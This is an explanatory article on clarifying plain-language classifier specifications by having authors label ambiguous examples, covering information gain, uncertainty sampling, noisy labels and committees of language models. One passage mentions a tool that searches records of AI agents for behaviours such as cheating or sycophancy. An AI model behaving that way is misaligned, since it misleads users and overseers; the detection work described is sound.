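# Labelling ambiguous examples to clarify a classifier specification written in plain language

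## Why does a written classification rule leave cases undecided?

A classifier sorts items by whether they belong to a category. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. Building one used to mean collecting thousands of examples and training a model on them. Now a person can describe the category in ordinary language, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) classifies each item by comparing it with the description. The description is called the specification, and the person who writes it is its author.

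A specification of one or two sentences cannot cover every item. Someone who writes "offers on camping equipment" may have a firm opinion about whether rain jackets count but not have written it down. One remedy is to show the writer a few items on which the description is unclear, ask whether each one belongs, and revise the specification to fit the answers. How well this works depends a good deal on why the description was unclear.

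### From description to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion along with the reasoning behind it. A traditional moderation classifier is trained without the policy text. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, and the classifier infers a rule from what the rejected examples have in common. Changing the policy then means retraining the classifier, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard it only means editing the text. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy alone.

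OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts for a policy: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what does not, and a few short examples close to the boundary. In the simplest set-up, the model answers 1 for a violation and 0 for everything else. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending unclear cases to a human reviewer. Even a carefully drafted policy leaves some cases undecided. The guide's own sample policy defines spam partly as "low-value promotional content", and two sensible people could disagree about what counts as "low-value".

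Personal filters are probably the most familiar use of written descriptions. In August 2026 Google announced that people would soon be able to tune Discover, its feed of articles and videos, in their own words. Google's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* includes a sample request for videos about weekend road trips "but no camping". YouTube announced feeds that viewers build from conversational prompts (Keverenge, *YouTube is finally giving you more control*, 2026), and Facebook invited users to steer their feeds with written prompts (MediaPost, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*, 2026). For shoppers who already know what they want, Grush's *How to track Black Friday deals* (2026) recommends the scheduled tasks built into the main chatbots.

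OpenAI built its models for content moderation, and institutions with no engineers have tried something similar. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

Researchers also write specifications for behaviour they want to find in AI systems. In Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, a user describes a behaviour in plain language, such as "Cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility", and a language model judge looks for it in records of an AI system's actions. That description is fairly precise, but notions such as "cheating" or "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear) are much fuzzier, and Transluce offers to turn them into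 a detailed decision procedure. A talk on the tool, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, acknowledges that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy.

### A shopper and four open questions

Suppose a shopper gives an AI assistant this specification: "tell me about offers on camping equipment". Tents and sleeping bags are easy. Four kinds of product are not, and here is one item of each kind:

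- Outdoor clothing: a waterproof hiking jacket at 40% off.
- Children's play tents: a pop-up castle for a bedroom floor.
- Portable power stations: a battery the size of a toolbox, with wall sockets, advertised for campsites and for power cuts at home.
- Camper-van accessories: a swivel base that lets a van's passenger seat turn round.

Each kind of product involves an unstated distinction, a difference between items that matters to the author but that the specification does not mention. An interpretation is one complete way of reading the specification, which gives every item a label. If the four questions are independent and each has a yes-or-no answer, the specification has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 interpretations. A two-person tent is accepted under all sixteen, and a toaster is rejected under all of them. The swivel base is accepted under eight and rejected under the other eight, so it is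 an ambiguous example, an item that reasonable interpretations label differently.

The model has to label an item even when the rule leaves it undecided. When a system asks only for a 0 or a 1, the label for a jacket that half the readings accept looks as certain as the label for the tent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a term has several legitimate readings and the model applies just one, so the rule's author never learns that there was a choice. This hides both the alternative readings and the fact that an item was borderline, which they treat as separate losses. Their example of a borderline case is the Bible under the Iowa law, where a plain yes or no hides why it was hard to classify.

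Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well models fill in requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases the model satisfied an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, that share fell to 22.9%. The exact figures are weak evidence about a classifier today, because the study used writing tasks and models from 2024 and early 2025. The gap between the figures matters more, because it shows that the models filled in what nearly everyone wants but did worse on corner cases, where a shopper's unstated distinctions tend to be.

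The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt omitted, almost twice the rate for requirements that it stated. The shopper could therefore stop seeing power stations in the results because a company updated its model, even though the specification hadn't changed.

Trying to write everything down in advance has two problems. First, authors are poor judges of what needs writing. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from real developers' prompts, models still met 65.2% of them, so much of that text was redundant. Second, longer prompts can reduce accuracy. It dropped by as much as 19% as the team added requirements to a prompt, and OpenAI reports that its models work best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 words. Newer models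 may well handle longer policies. But a shopper who tried to rule on every product that a camping shop might sell would still miss some, even after writing for a long time.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

An expression is ambiguous when it has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. In the shopper's sentence, "camping" can mean sleeping in a tent or touring in a van, and the label for the swivel base depends on which one the shopper meant.

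A word is vague when the boundary of what it covers is unclear. "Tall" has one meaning, but there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Among power stations, a pocket-sized battery for a lantern is clearly camping gear and a unit that can run a house clearly isn't, but the word "equipment" doesn't settle where between them the category ends. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. For example, even once "harmful" is defined as emotional harm, how much distress is enough remains undecided.

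An underspecified request lacks information that the task needs, even though its words may be clear. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "List top customers", which cannot be carried out properly until someone explains whether "top" refers to revenue or to the number of orders. Similarly, the shopper gave no budget or tent size, and a model cannot work out either from the meaning of "camping".

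Writers in this field define their terms differently. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, follow linguistics in using underspecification as the broad term for any expression that needs outside context to fix its meaning. Their four types are a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference (the football Giants or the baseball Giants), an unclear perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) and an unstated standard (the "best" smartwatches). They ran an automatic detector on four standard sets of test questions, and it flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of each set as underspecified. These shares are rough, because the detector was right only about three times in four on questions with known answers. Still, a sizeable fraction of the test questions apparently lack the single correct answer their writers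 expected.

The categories matter for a classifier mainly because they affect how easy the gap is to notice. Pu and colleagues took complete instructions for AI agents and made them less specific in different ways. When they deleted a detail, agents sometimes noticed and asked about it, but when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. "Camping equipment" is also a vague phrase that looks complete, so neither the model nor the shopper has much reason to question it.

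### Four sources of the gap, and what a label can repair

From here on, a label is the author's own verdict on whether one item is in or out. When the assistant sends the shopper an unwanted item, the mistake can have four different causes that look the same from outside.

The rule's author may have known the distinction but not written it down. The shopper has a wardrobe full of rain jackets and wants no more, but did not think this worth saying. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. A person who says they enjoy tennis articles knows whether they are following the professional circuit or trying to improve their own serve, but has not said which. This kind of gap is the easiest to fix with a label, because the author already knows the answer and can give it in a second.

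A rule can also leave a case undecided because its author never thought of it. Hardly anyone looking for camping gear thinks about plastic castles until they see one in the results and wonder whether it counts. A label fills this gap too, but the shopper is now making a decision rather than reporting one they had already made.

Sometimes the person writing the rule has no settled view. The shopper might like a power station or think it extravagant, and might answer differently after a power cut. The label then records only what the shopper thought at that moment, and making it a firm rule in the specification would overstate what the shopper believes. People's judgements also shift as they see more items, so labelling examples can clarify the specification only partly at best.

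Lastly, the author may have written the distinction clearly and the model misread it. For example, a shopper adds "nothing for camper vans", but the assistant still sends an awning that fits only a van, because the listing calls it a tent. Labelling the awning exposes the error but adds nothing that the specification lacked. The shopper needs plainer wording, an example in the text or a better model. A second sentence about vans would only make the specification longer. One test is to give the specification and the item to a stranger. If the stranger can reach the author's verdict from the text alone, the model misread the specification.

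Real cases cannot always be traced to a single cause. In a study by Li and colleagues that compared ways for a language model to learn what a person wants, one participant wrote that an email address accepted by a website "should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted user@domain.edu. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that users may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. The participant may instead have been thinking of companies and forgotten about universities. This one example fits both explanations equally well.

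The anecdote shows that a specification can be clear and still give the wrong result. The participant's rule clearly excluded .edu addresses, so a procedure that looks only for items on which the specification is unclear would miss the address in question.

An editor could fix a specification without consulting anybody if wording were the only problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested that idea on rubrics, the written criteria that a language model uses to grade text. Five judge models from three companies applied each rubric, and an editor model without access to human verdicts rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance. Rewriting other, randomly chosen clauses produced little of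 that gain.

Agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The difference was −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021) on a measure of how similarly two raters rank items. Han and Kim found no reliable improvement of either kind on the two other datasets, medical conversations and casual dialogue. One positive result out of three is weak support for a general claim, and grading summaries differs from sorting offers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an editor can choose one reading of an unclear clause and the judges will follow it, but the clause doesn't show which reading the experts had in mind. For the first three causes, a person has to supply the missing information.

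People do not find it easy to supply that piece unaided. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) reports an experiment in which 37 non-programmers built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting produced the best filters, but participants struggled with all three methods to refine a filter after the first attempt.

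### Pools, choices and scores

The pool is the set of unlabelled items that a system can ask about. For the shopper, it might be every offer that a few hundred shops posted this week. The shopper could label items from the pool at random, but most would be obvious cases, such as tents and toasters. In active learning, the system chooses which items the person labels next, aiming to pick those whose labels will be most informative.

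To measure whether the labels helped, the author needs a held-out test set, a second group of items that they label but never use to revise the specification. Suppose the shopper labels 100 offers for this set and wants 20 of them. Using the original sentence, the model accepts 24. A confusion table compares the shopper's labels with the model's.

| | Shopper's label: in | Shopper's label: out |
|---|---|---|
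| Model accepts | 15 | 9 |
| Model rejects | 5 | 71 |

Precision is the share of accepted items that belong, here 15 out of 24, or 0.63. Recall is the share of belonging items that the model accepts, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.68. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by accepting everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by accepting a single safe item (the reverse). Plain accuracy is more forgiving. The model above is right on 86 offers out of 100, but a model that rejected every offer would be right on 80 and would be useless to the shopper.

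Suppose that six of the nine wrong acceptances are jackets and the other three are play tents. If the shopper adds "no clothing" and the model applies this rule, precision rises to 15 out of 18 and F1 to 0.79. A sentence excluding play tents would raise F1 only to 0.73, because it affects fewer offers.

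## What can one label reveal about an unstated distinction?

Suppose the shopper labels the swivel base "out". Eight of the sixteen interpretations accept it, so those eight must be wrong. Labelling the hiking jacket then leaves four interpretations, labelling the play tent leaves two, and labelling the power station leaves one. Three labels would not have been enough, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations.

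Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* that if all the remaining possibilities are equally likely, the most informative yes-or-no question divides them into equal halves. All sixteen interpretations give the two-person tent the same label, so labelling it would not help the system choose among them.

The count of four depends on the generous assumptions that the shopper never makes a mistake, the right interpretation is among the sixteen, and the system can find an item that isolates each distinction.

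### Updating the interpretations

Instead of crossing interpretations out, a system can give each one a probability and adjust it after every label. Write θ for an interpretation, x for an item and y for the label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

new weight of θ = old weight of θ × p(y | x, θ)

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the shopper would give this label if θ were the right interpretation. The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If every interpretation makes a firm prediction, p(y | x, θ) is either 1 or 0 and the rule amounts to crossing out. That is unforgiving, because if the shopper taps the wrong button once, the right interpretation disappears and no later label can bring it back.

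*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies a softer version to classification rules written in ordinary language. A language model proposes ten candidate rules, and each label multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted it and by 0.05 if it did not. With these factors, rejecting the swivel base would leave eight of the shopper's interpretations with a probability of 11.9% each and the other eight with 0.6% each. If the shopper rejected it by mistake, two correct labels for other van accessories would more than offset the error.

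In one test, the hidden rule was that four whole numbers add up to an even number. When five separately learned rules voted with equal weight, they were right only 67.2% of the time, because the wrong rules outvoted the right ones. The weighted set of rules was right every time. These were small artificial tasks with 100 labels each, far more than a shopper would give, so they show little more than that the bookkeeping works.

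Reweighting doesn't help if the right interpretation is missing from the set. The shopper might want only jackets that fold into their own pocket. None of the sixteen interpretations contains that rule, so if the shopper accepted one jacket and rejected another because of it, a system limited to those interpretations would treat the conflict as a labelling mistake.

Language models are not especially good at listing possible hypotheses. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that models gave too much weight to a few hypotheses and often proposed ones that contradicted earlier answers. Their system therefore prompts the model for a varied batch and checks each hypothesis against every past answer. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes another remedy, in which a language model rewrites the rules that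 fit the labels worst and keeps the good ones unchanged. This rewriting could add a rule about folding jackets to the set.

### Expected information gain

The system has to choose an item before it knows the label, so it needs an estimate of how much the label will teach it. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and measured in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

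which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. Sixteen equally likely interpretations have an entropy of 4 bits, and a perfect halving removes one of them. The expected information gain of an item x is

EIG(x) = H[ E_θ p(y | x, θ) ] − E_θ H[ p(y | x, θ) ]

where E_θ means the average over the interpretations, weighted by their current probabilities.

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, calculated by averaging the predictions of all the interpretations and measuring the uncertainty of the result. The second term is calculated by measuring the uncertainty under each interpretation and averaging those values. It is the uncertainty that would remain even if the right interpretation were known. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between interpretations.

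Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). They showed that the formula equals the expected fall in entropy over the interpretations. Using the formula is much easier than computing that fall directly, because the system does not have to work out new weights for every label the person might give.

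Two more offers on the shopper's list show why the subtraction matters. The fifth is an "outdoor mystery box" with undisclosed contents, and nobody can tell whether it belongs, whatever the shopper thinks about jackets and vans. The sixth is a power station that fits only under a camper van's seat. The shopper wants it only if both power stations and van accessories count.

| Item | Predictions | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty within interpretations | Information gain |
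|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person tent | all 16 say "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swivel base | 8 say "in", 8 say "out" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Under-seat power station | 4 say "in", 12 say "out" | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Mystery box | all 16 say 50–50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The swivel base and the mystery box have the same total uncertainty, but only the swivel base is worth asking about, because a label for the box would give the system information only about that box. If the shopper accepts the under-seat power station, the label settles two distinctions at once, but three times out of four the answer will be "out", which eliminates only four interpretations.

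Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with the game of 20 Questions, where a system guesses a famous person. The question of whether the person is European has a total uncertainty of 0.97 bits and a gain of 0.80. The question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a total uncertainty of 0.89 bits but a gain of only 0.01, because knowing that the person is Hugh Laurie would hardly help anyone predict which he prefers.

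People can also disagree while each is fairly sure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five people judged whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it, or did neither. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.67 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 5.39 when they all agreed. Confident disagreement suggests that the text supports several interpretations, and a label from the text's author can show which one they meant.

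### Uncertainty sampling

Choosing items by the classifier's uncertainty is older than any of this work on language models. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced it under the name uncertainty sampling. Their classifier had no written specification and learned entirely from labelled text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build an initial classifier.
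2. Apply it to every unlabelled item.
3. Find the few items about which it is least certain.
4. Ask a person to label them.
5. Train a new classifier on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2 for as long as the person is willing.

They tested it on headlines from the Associated Press, using ten topics that each covered less than 0.5% of the headlines. Each run began with three headlines on the topic. In each of 249 rounds, the program then chose four more headlines and looked up their labels in the agency's records. For most topics, a classifier trained on the resulting 999 labels did about as well as one trained on all 319,463 headlines, or better. For example, the F1 score for stories about bonds was 0.64 with the chosen labels and 0.51 with the full set. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score. Every method failed on one topic, "tickertalk".

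The figure of 500 may exaggerate the advantage of the small chosen sample. Training on a few chosen headlines should not work better than training on all of them, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their training method made poor use of large sets.

They also acknowledged two theoretical failings of relying on a single classifier. The classifier underestimates the true uncertainty, and it may be unrepresentative of the others that fit the same labels. Both could affect the shopper. If the model has learned the interpretation in which jackets count, it classifies jackets with certainty and so never selects one for labelling.

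Lewis and Gale discuss an alternative, query by committee, which picks two classifiers at random from those that fit the labels so far and requests labels for items that the two classify differently. They considered its assumptions unrealistic because the supporting theory requires error-free labels and a perfect classifier in the set.

Using total uncertainty alone also leads to the opposite mistake. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a system guided by it can keep selecting items that are noisy whichever interpretation is right. The shopper would get one mystery box after another. The formula defines the disagreement between interpretations that has to be estimated, but not how to estimate it in practice.

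### How long random labelling takes

Now suppose that each of the four distinctions decides 2.5% of a large catalogue, with no overlap, and that the shopper labels offers at random. One offer in ten bears on some distinction, so the first useful label arrives after 10 offers on average. With three distinctions left, the next takes 13.3 offers. The third takes 20 and the last takes 40. In total,

40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 83 labels

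compared with four chosen ones. The chance that the first four random labels include even one useful offer is only 34%. If each distinction decided 0.25% of the catalogue, random labelling would take about 833 labels, and four chosen ones would still be enough.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the chosen labels, because it assumes that the system has already identified the four distinctions and only lacks the answers. Labelling random offers can reveal a distinction that nobody thought of. A held-out test set also needs random offers, because the four chosen ones are all difficult and the model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on the catalogue.

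### Why overall accuracy barely moves

The four distinctions decide 10% of the catalogue. If the model's default reading is wrong half the time and everything else is right, its expected error is 5%. Resolving one distinction removes 2.5% × 1/2 = 1.25 percentage points of error on average, and labels for all four remove an expected 5 points. This limit depends on how much of the catalogue is in dispute, so choosing examples more cleverly cannot raise it.

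For any one distinction, the label removes 2.5 points if the default was wrong and nothing otherwise. Even the larger change would be hard to detect with a test set of 100 random offers, because the set would contain only two or three jackets and accuracy measured on 100 offers typically varies by about two points by chance.

The shopper may still notice a big difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 offers, 50 are plainly camping equipment and 25 are jackets that the shopper doesn't want. If the model wrongly accepts the jackets and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 97.5%, yet a third of the 75 offers it sends are jackets. If one label leads the model to reject all the jackets, accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, but precision rises from 0.67 to 1 and F1 from 0.80 to 1. Accuracy was already high because it includes the 925 other offers, such as toasters, which the model correctly rejects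 and the shopper never sees.

Information gain has the reverse problem, because it does not depend on how many items a distinction decides. Suppose the interpretations also disagree about harnesses for horse-drawn caravans, which make up one offer in 10,000. Labelling a harness gains 1 bit, as much as labelling a jacket.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, found that this problem occurs in practice. As they enlarged the pool, it included more odd items, the standard formula selected them, and the classifier's accuracy fell. They propose measuring how much information a label is expected to give about the label of another item, drawn at random from those the system will have to classify. By that measure, the jacket scores 0.025 bits and the harness 0.0001, a ratio of 250 to 1.

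Even then, bits measure only how much the system learns, not how much the shopper benefits. Suppose giving a label takes five seconds and each wrong verdict wastes two seconds. Over the next 1,000 offers, the jacket label saves an average of 25 seconds and the harness label saves an average of 0.1 seconds, so only the jacket is worth asking about.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reasons in this way. It asks a question only if the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the burden of asking. Versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty instead gave answers that were nearly as good, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The users were simulated, so the burden on a real person's patience is a guess.

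Some uncertainty does not need to be resolved. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study people's choices between pairs of answers and distinguish how wide a system's uncertainty is from whether it could change the verdict. If the whole range of plausible scores favours one answer, there is no need to ask, however wide the range. A narrower range is worth asking about if it includes a tie. Likewise, a camping stove might be much more central to "camping equipment" under some interpretations than others, but if it counts under all of them, the shopper need not label it.

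### When the label may be wrong

People misread listings, tap the wrong button and change their minds. Suppose the shopper's label is right 80% of the time. The total uncertainty about the swivel base is still 1 bit, but the uncertainty within each interpretation is now 0.72 bits, because even the right interpretation doesn't always predict the label. The gain therefore falls to 0.28 bits, and settling all four distinctions with near certainty would take at least 14 labels on average.

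| How often labels are right | Information from one label (bits) | Probability of the favoured answer after one label | After two matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 60% | 69% |

The drop from 95% to 80% removes more than half the information. This favours clear listings and a "not sure" button, even if that means fewer labels. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave wrong answers and "I don't know" out of their model, but they mention that questions could be penalised if their answers are likely to be uncertain. Subtracting the uncertainty within interpretations applies this penalty.

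The table assumes that each mistake is independent of the others. If the shopper thinks the swivel base is a camping chair, they will give it the same wrong label again, and the system will become more confident without new evidence. A different van accessory is therefore a better second test.

One kind of mistake may also be more common than the other. A shopper in a hurry may let an unwanted offer through more often than they reject a wanted one, so "out" is stronger evidence than "in". *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* allows for this with separate error rates for the two kinds of mistake. Its experiments used a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. A model that treated rules as approximate accounted for 57% of the variation in players' accuracy across rules and types of test, compared with 10% for a model that treated them as exact. The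 hidden rules were exact, so people apparently expect exceptions even where there are none. A system that treats their labels as infallible makes an assumption they do not share.

### The reason behind a label

So far each item has tested one distinction with two possible answers, which is optimistic. Suppose the play tent, a pop-up castle, costs £15 and the shopper rejects it. The reason could be that it is a toy, that it is for children, or that anything so cheap will fall apart. All three reasons lead to the same label, so the label cannot distinguish between them, however reliable it is.

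These rules have very different effects on the rest of the catalogue. "No toys" affects a handful of offers. "Nothing for children" also excludes small sleeping bags, and "nothing under £20" excludes tent pegs, mugs and gas canisters. If an editing model adds the price rule to the specification without confirming it, the rule could hide more offers the shopper wants than offers they don't want.

A second item can separate the reasons if it shares one of the suspect properties with the castle and lacks the others.

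| Item | If the rule is "no toys" | If the rule is "nothing for children" | If the rule is "nothing under £20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up castle, £15 | out | out | out |
| Child's sleeping bag, £35 | in | out | in |
| Steel mug, £8 | in | in | out |

If the shopper rejects the sleeping bag, the reason was that the play tent is for children. If they accept it, a label for the mug shows whether the reason was toys or price. With three equally likely reasons, this takes 1.67 further labels on average. The shopper may also have had two reasons at once. Someone who wants nothing for children and nothing under £20 would reject both the sleeping bag and the mug. The sixteen interpretations were an undercount, because the yes-or-no question about play tents covers at least three different rules, and the question about jackets may cover as many.

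Riedler and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often annotators keep a label but change their reason for it. Five annotators judged each statement twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described, and explained their answer each time. Of the 850 pairs of explanations compared, 157 gave a different reason for the same label, and in 234 both the label and the reason stayed much the same. The reason therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label clearly did not, so the labels alone hid many differences in reasoning. The share would probably be lower for a shopper looking at ordinary listings, because the photograph gave the annotators new evidence and the team examined only statements on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted.

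The system can also ask the person about the contrast directly. *Talking Back* (2025) sketches a dialogue in which the system points out that a new label seems to conflict with an earlier one for a very similar item. The person can correct one of the labels or name the property that distinguishes the two items. The shopper might reply that the castle, unlike the two-person tent, is a toy.

*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) analyses a formal version of this exchange. The system predicts a label and shows an earlier item to justify it. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects it and names a feature that separates the two items, as stripes separate a zebra from a horse. Earlier work had shown that such feedback makes it possible to learn some categories that are computationally hard to learn from labels alone, including certain rules of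 the form "A and B, or C and D".

That work assumed a person who never makes mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato allow for exceptions, such as the penguin in a lesson about birds, by having the system wait until several items point to the same feature before it narrows a rule. Waiting weakens the guarantee on how many wrong predictions the system can make. For a category made up of five groups of items, their formula gives a limit of 30 if there are no exceptions, however many features the items have, and 84 if there are two unrelated exceptions.

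## How does a system find the examples that the wording leaves open?

Ranking items by information gain requires knowing the rival interpretations and how probable each one is. In practice, a system starts with only the shopper's sentence, a pool of offers and one or more language models. To find a short list of ambiguous examples, some methods look for uncertainty in the models' verdicts. Others write out rival interpretations, choose items to label from across the pool, or generate new items.

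### Asking for a probability

The method that takes the least compute needs only one verdict per item. Before a language model writes a 1 or a 0, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers can read these probabilities for some models. If the two are close, such as 0.55 for the 1 and 0.45 for the 0, the system adds the item to the list of ambiguous examples. If the probabilities are hidden, the developer can ask the model to state a percentage instead.

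Token probabilities are less useful when the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually reached a verdict by the time the model writes its label, so the label's probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have reached the opposite verdict.

What the probability refers to also matters. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so 80% of the offers to which it gives a probability of 80% should turn out to belong. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that a calibrated model can still hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of people accept an item and 40% reject it. A model that predicts the majority's verdict with 100% confidence is right about the majority, so it has no calibration error, but its answer doesn't show that 40% disagreed.

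One study compared two ways of predicting how much people would disagree about hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. One prompt asked the model what share of people would say yes. The other asked for the most likely human answer, and the team counted the answers from ten runs. The stated share tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, probably in part because only the first prompt asked for a share. Even the best language-model setting reached a correlation with human disagreement of only 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the dataset.

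Models trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary chat models on the texts that divided people most, coming closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of their outputs, most were based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Running one prompt several times

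A developer can also run the same prompt repeatedly and count the verdicts, which vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random. With five runs, the entropy can only be 0 (unanimous), 0.72 bits (a 4–1 split) or 0.97 bits (a 3–2 split).

| Probability that the model accepts the offer | Chance of a unanimous result | Chance of a 4–1 split | Chance of a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 31% | 63% |
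| 0.7 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Five runs therefore catch nearly all the offers that the model is equally likely to accept or reject. But if the model accepts an offer with probability 0.9, all five runs will agree 59% of the time. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection of that offer.

Running a model more times measures its variability more precisely, but that variability may have little to do with whether people disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four language models each labelled the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The entropy of their answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. Only three to five people had labelled each comment, so the measure of human disagreement was rough. But a much smaller model trained on human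 labels reached a correlation of 0.47, so some of the disagreement that the language models missed was predictable.

A system can look for these examples by running a model on each text several times and noting where its verdict changes, but this works better with some models than others. The best recent evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), in which three doctoral students and 13 language models applied the same codebooks (written rules for classifying texts) to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Seven of the models classified every text ten times. GPT-OSS-20B changed its verdict at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and on 11% of the rest, which makes it useful for detecting texts that people disagree about. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer all ten times on 98% of the texts that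 divided the students. It changed its verdict on 2% of those texts and 1% of the rest, a difference that could be chance.

### A committee of prompts or models

Changing the prompt changes a model's labels more than rerunning the same prompt does. Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six components, such as the topic definition and the classification rules. For six of the seven models, labels varied more across versions on texts that divided the students than on texts they agreed on. One of the six was Qwen2.5-7B. Its repeated runs had been equally stable on both kinds of text, but its disagreement across prompts was two to three times as high on the texts that divided the students.

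The committee can also consist of different models. The entropy of 13 models' verdicts averaged about 0.2 bits when the student labellers were unanimous and about 0.5 bits when they split. Unclear wording caused much of the students' disagreement, at least in the one study where the team tested this. After the team rewrote that study's codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha.

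Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is more pessimistic about committees. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two models, a committee of k models is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

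independent votes. With nine models and r = 0.39, that comes to about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The correlation between their disagreement and human disagreement was only 0.30.

The two studies are compatible. Nakamura and colleagues compare averages for two groups of texts, and those averages can differ a lot even if the committee is unanimous on many texts that people disagree about. Disagreement within the committee is good evidence that a text is open, but unanimity is much weaker evidence that it is settled.

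Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Kohli's data, the company made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. A weak model added for variety may disagree only because it failed to follow the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

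### CLARIFY: a committee for research codebooks

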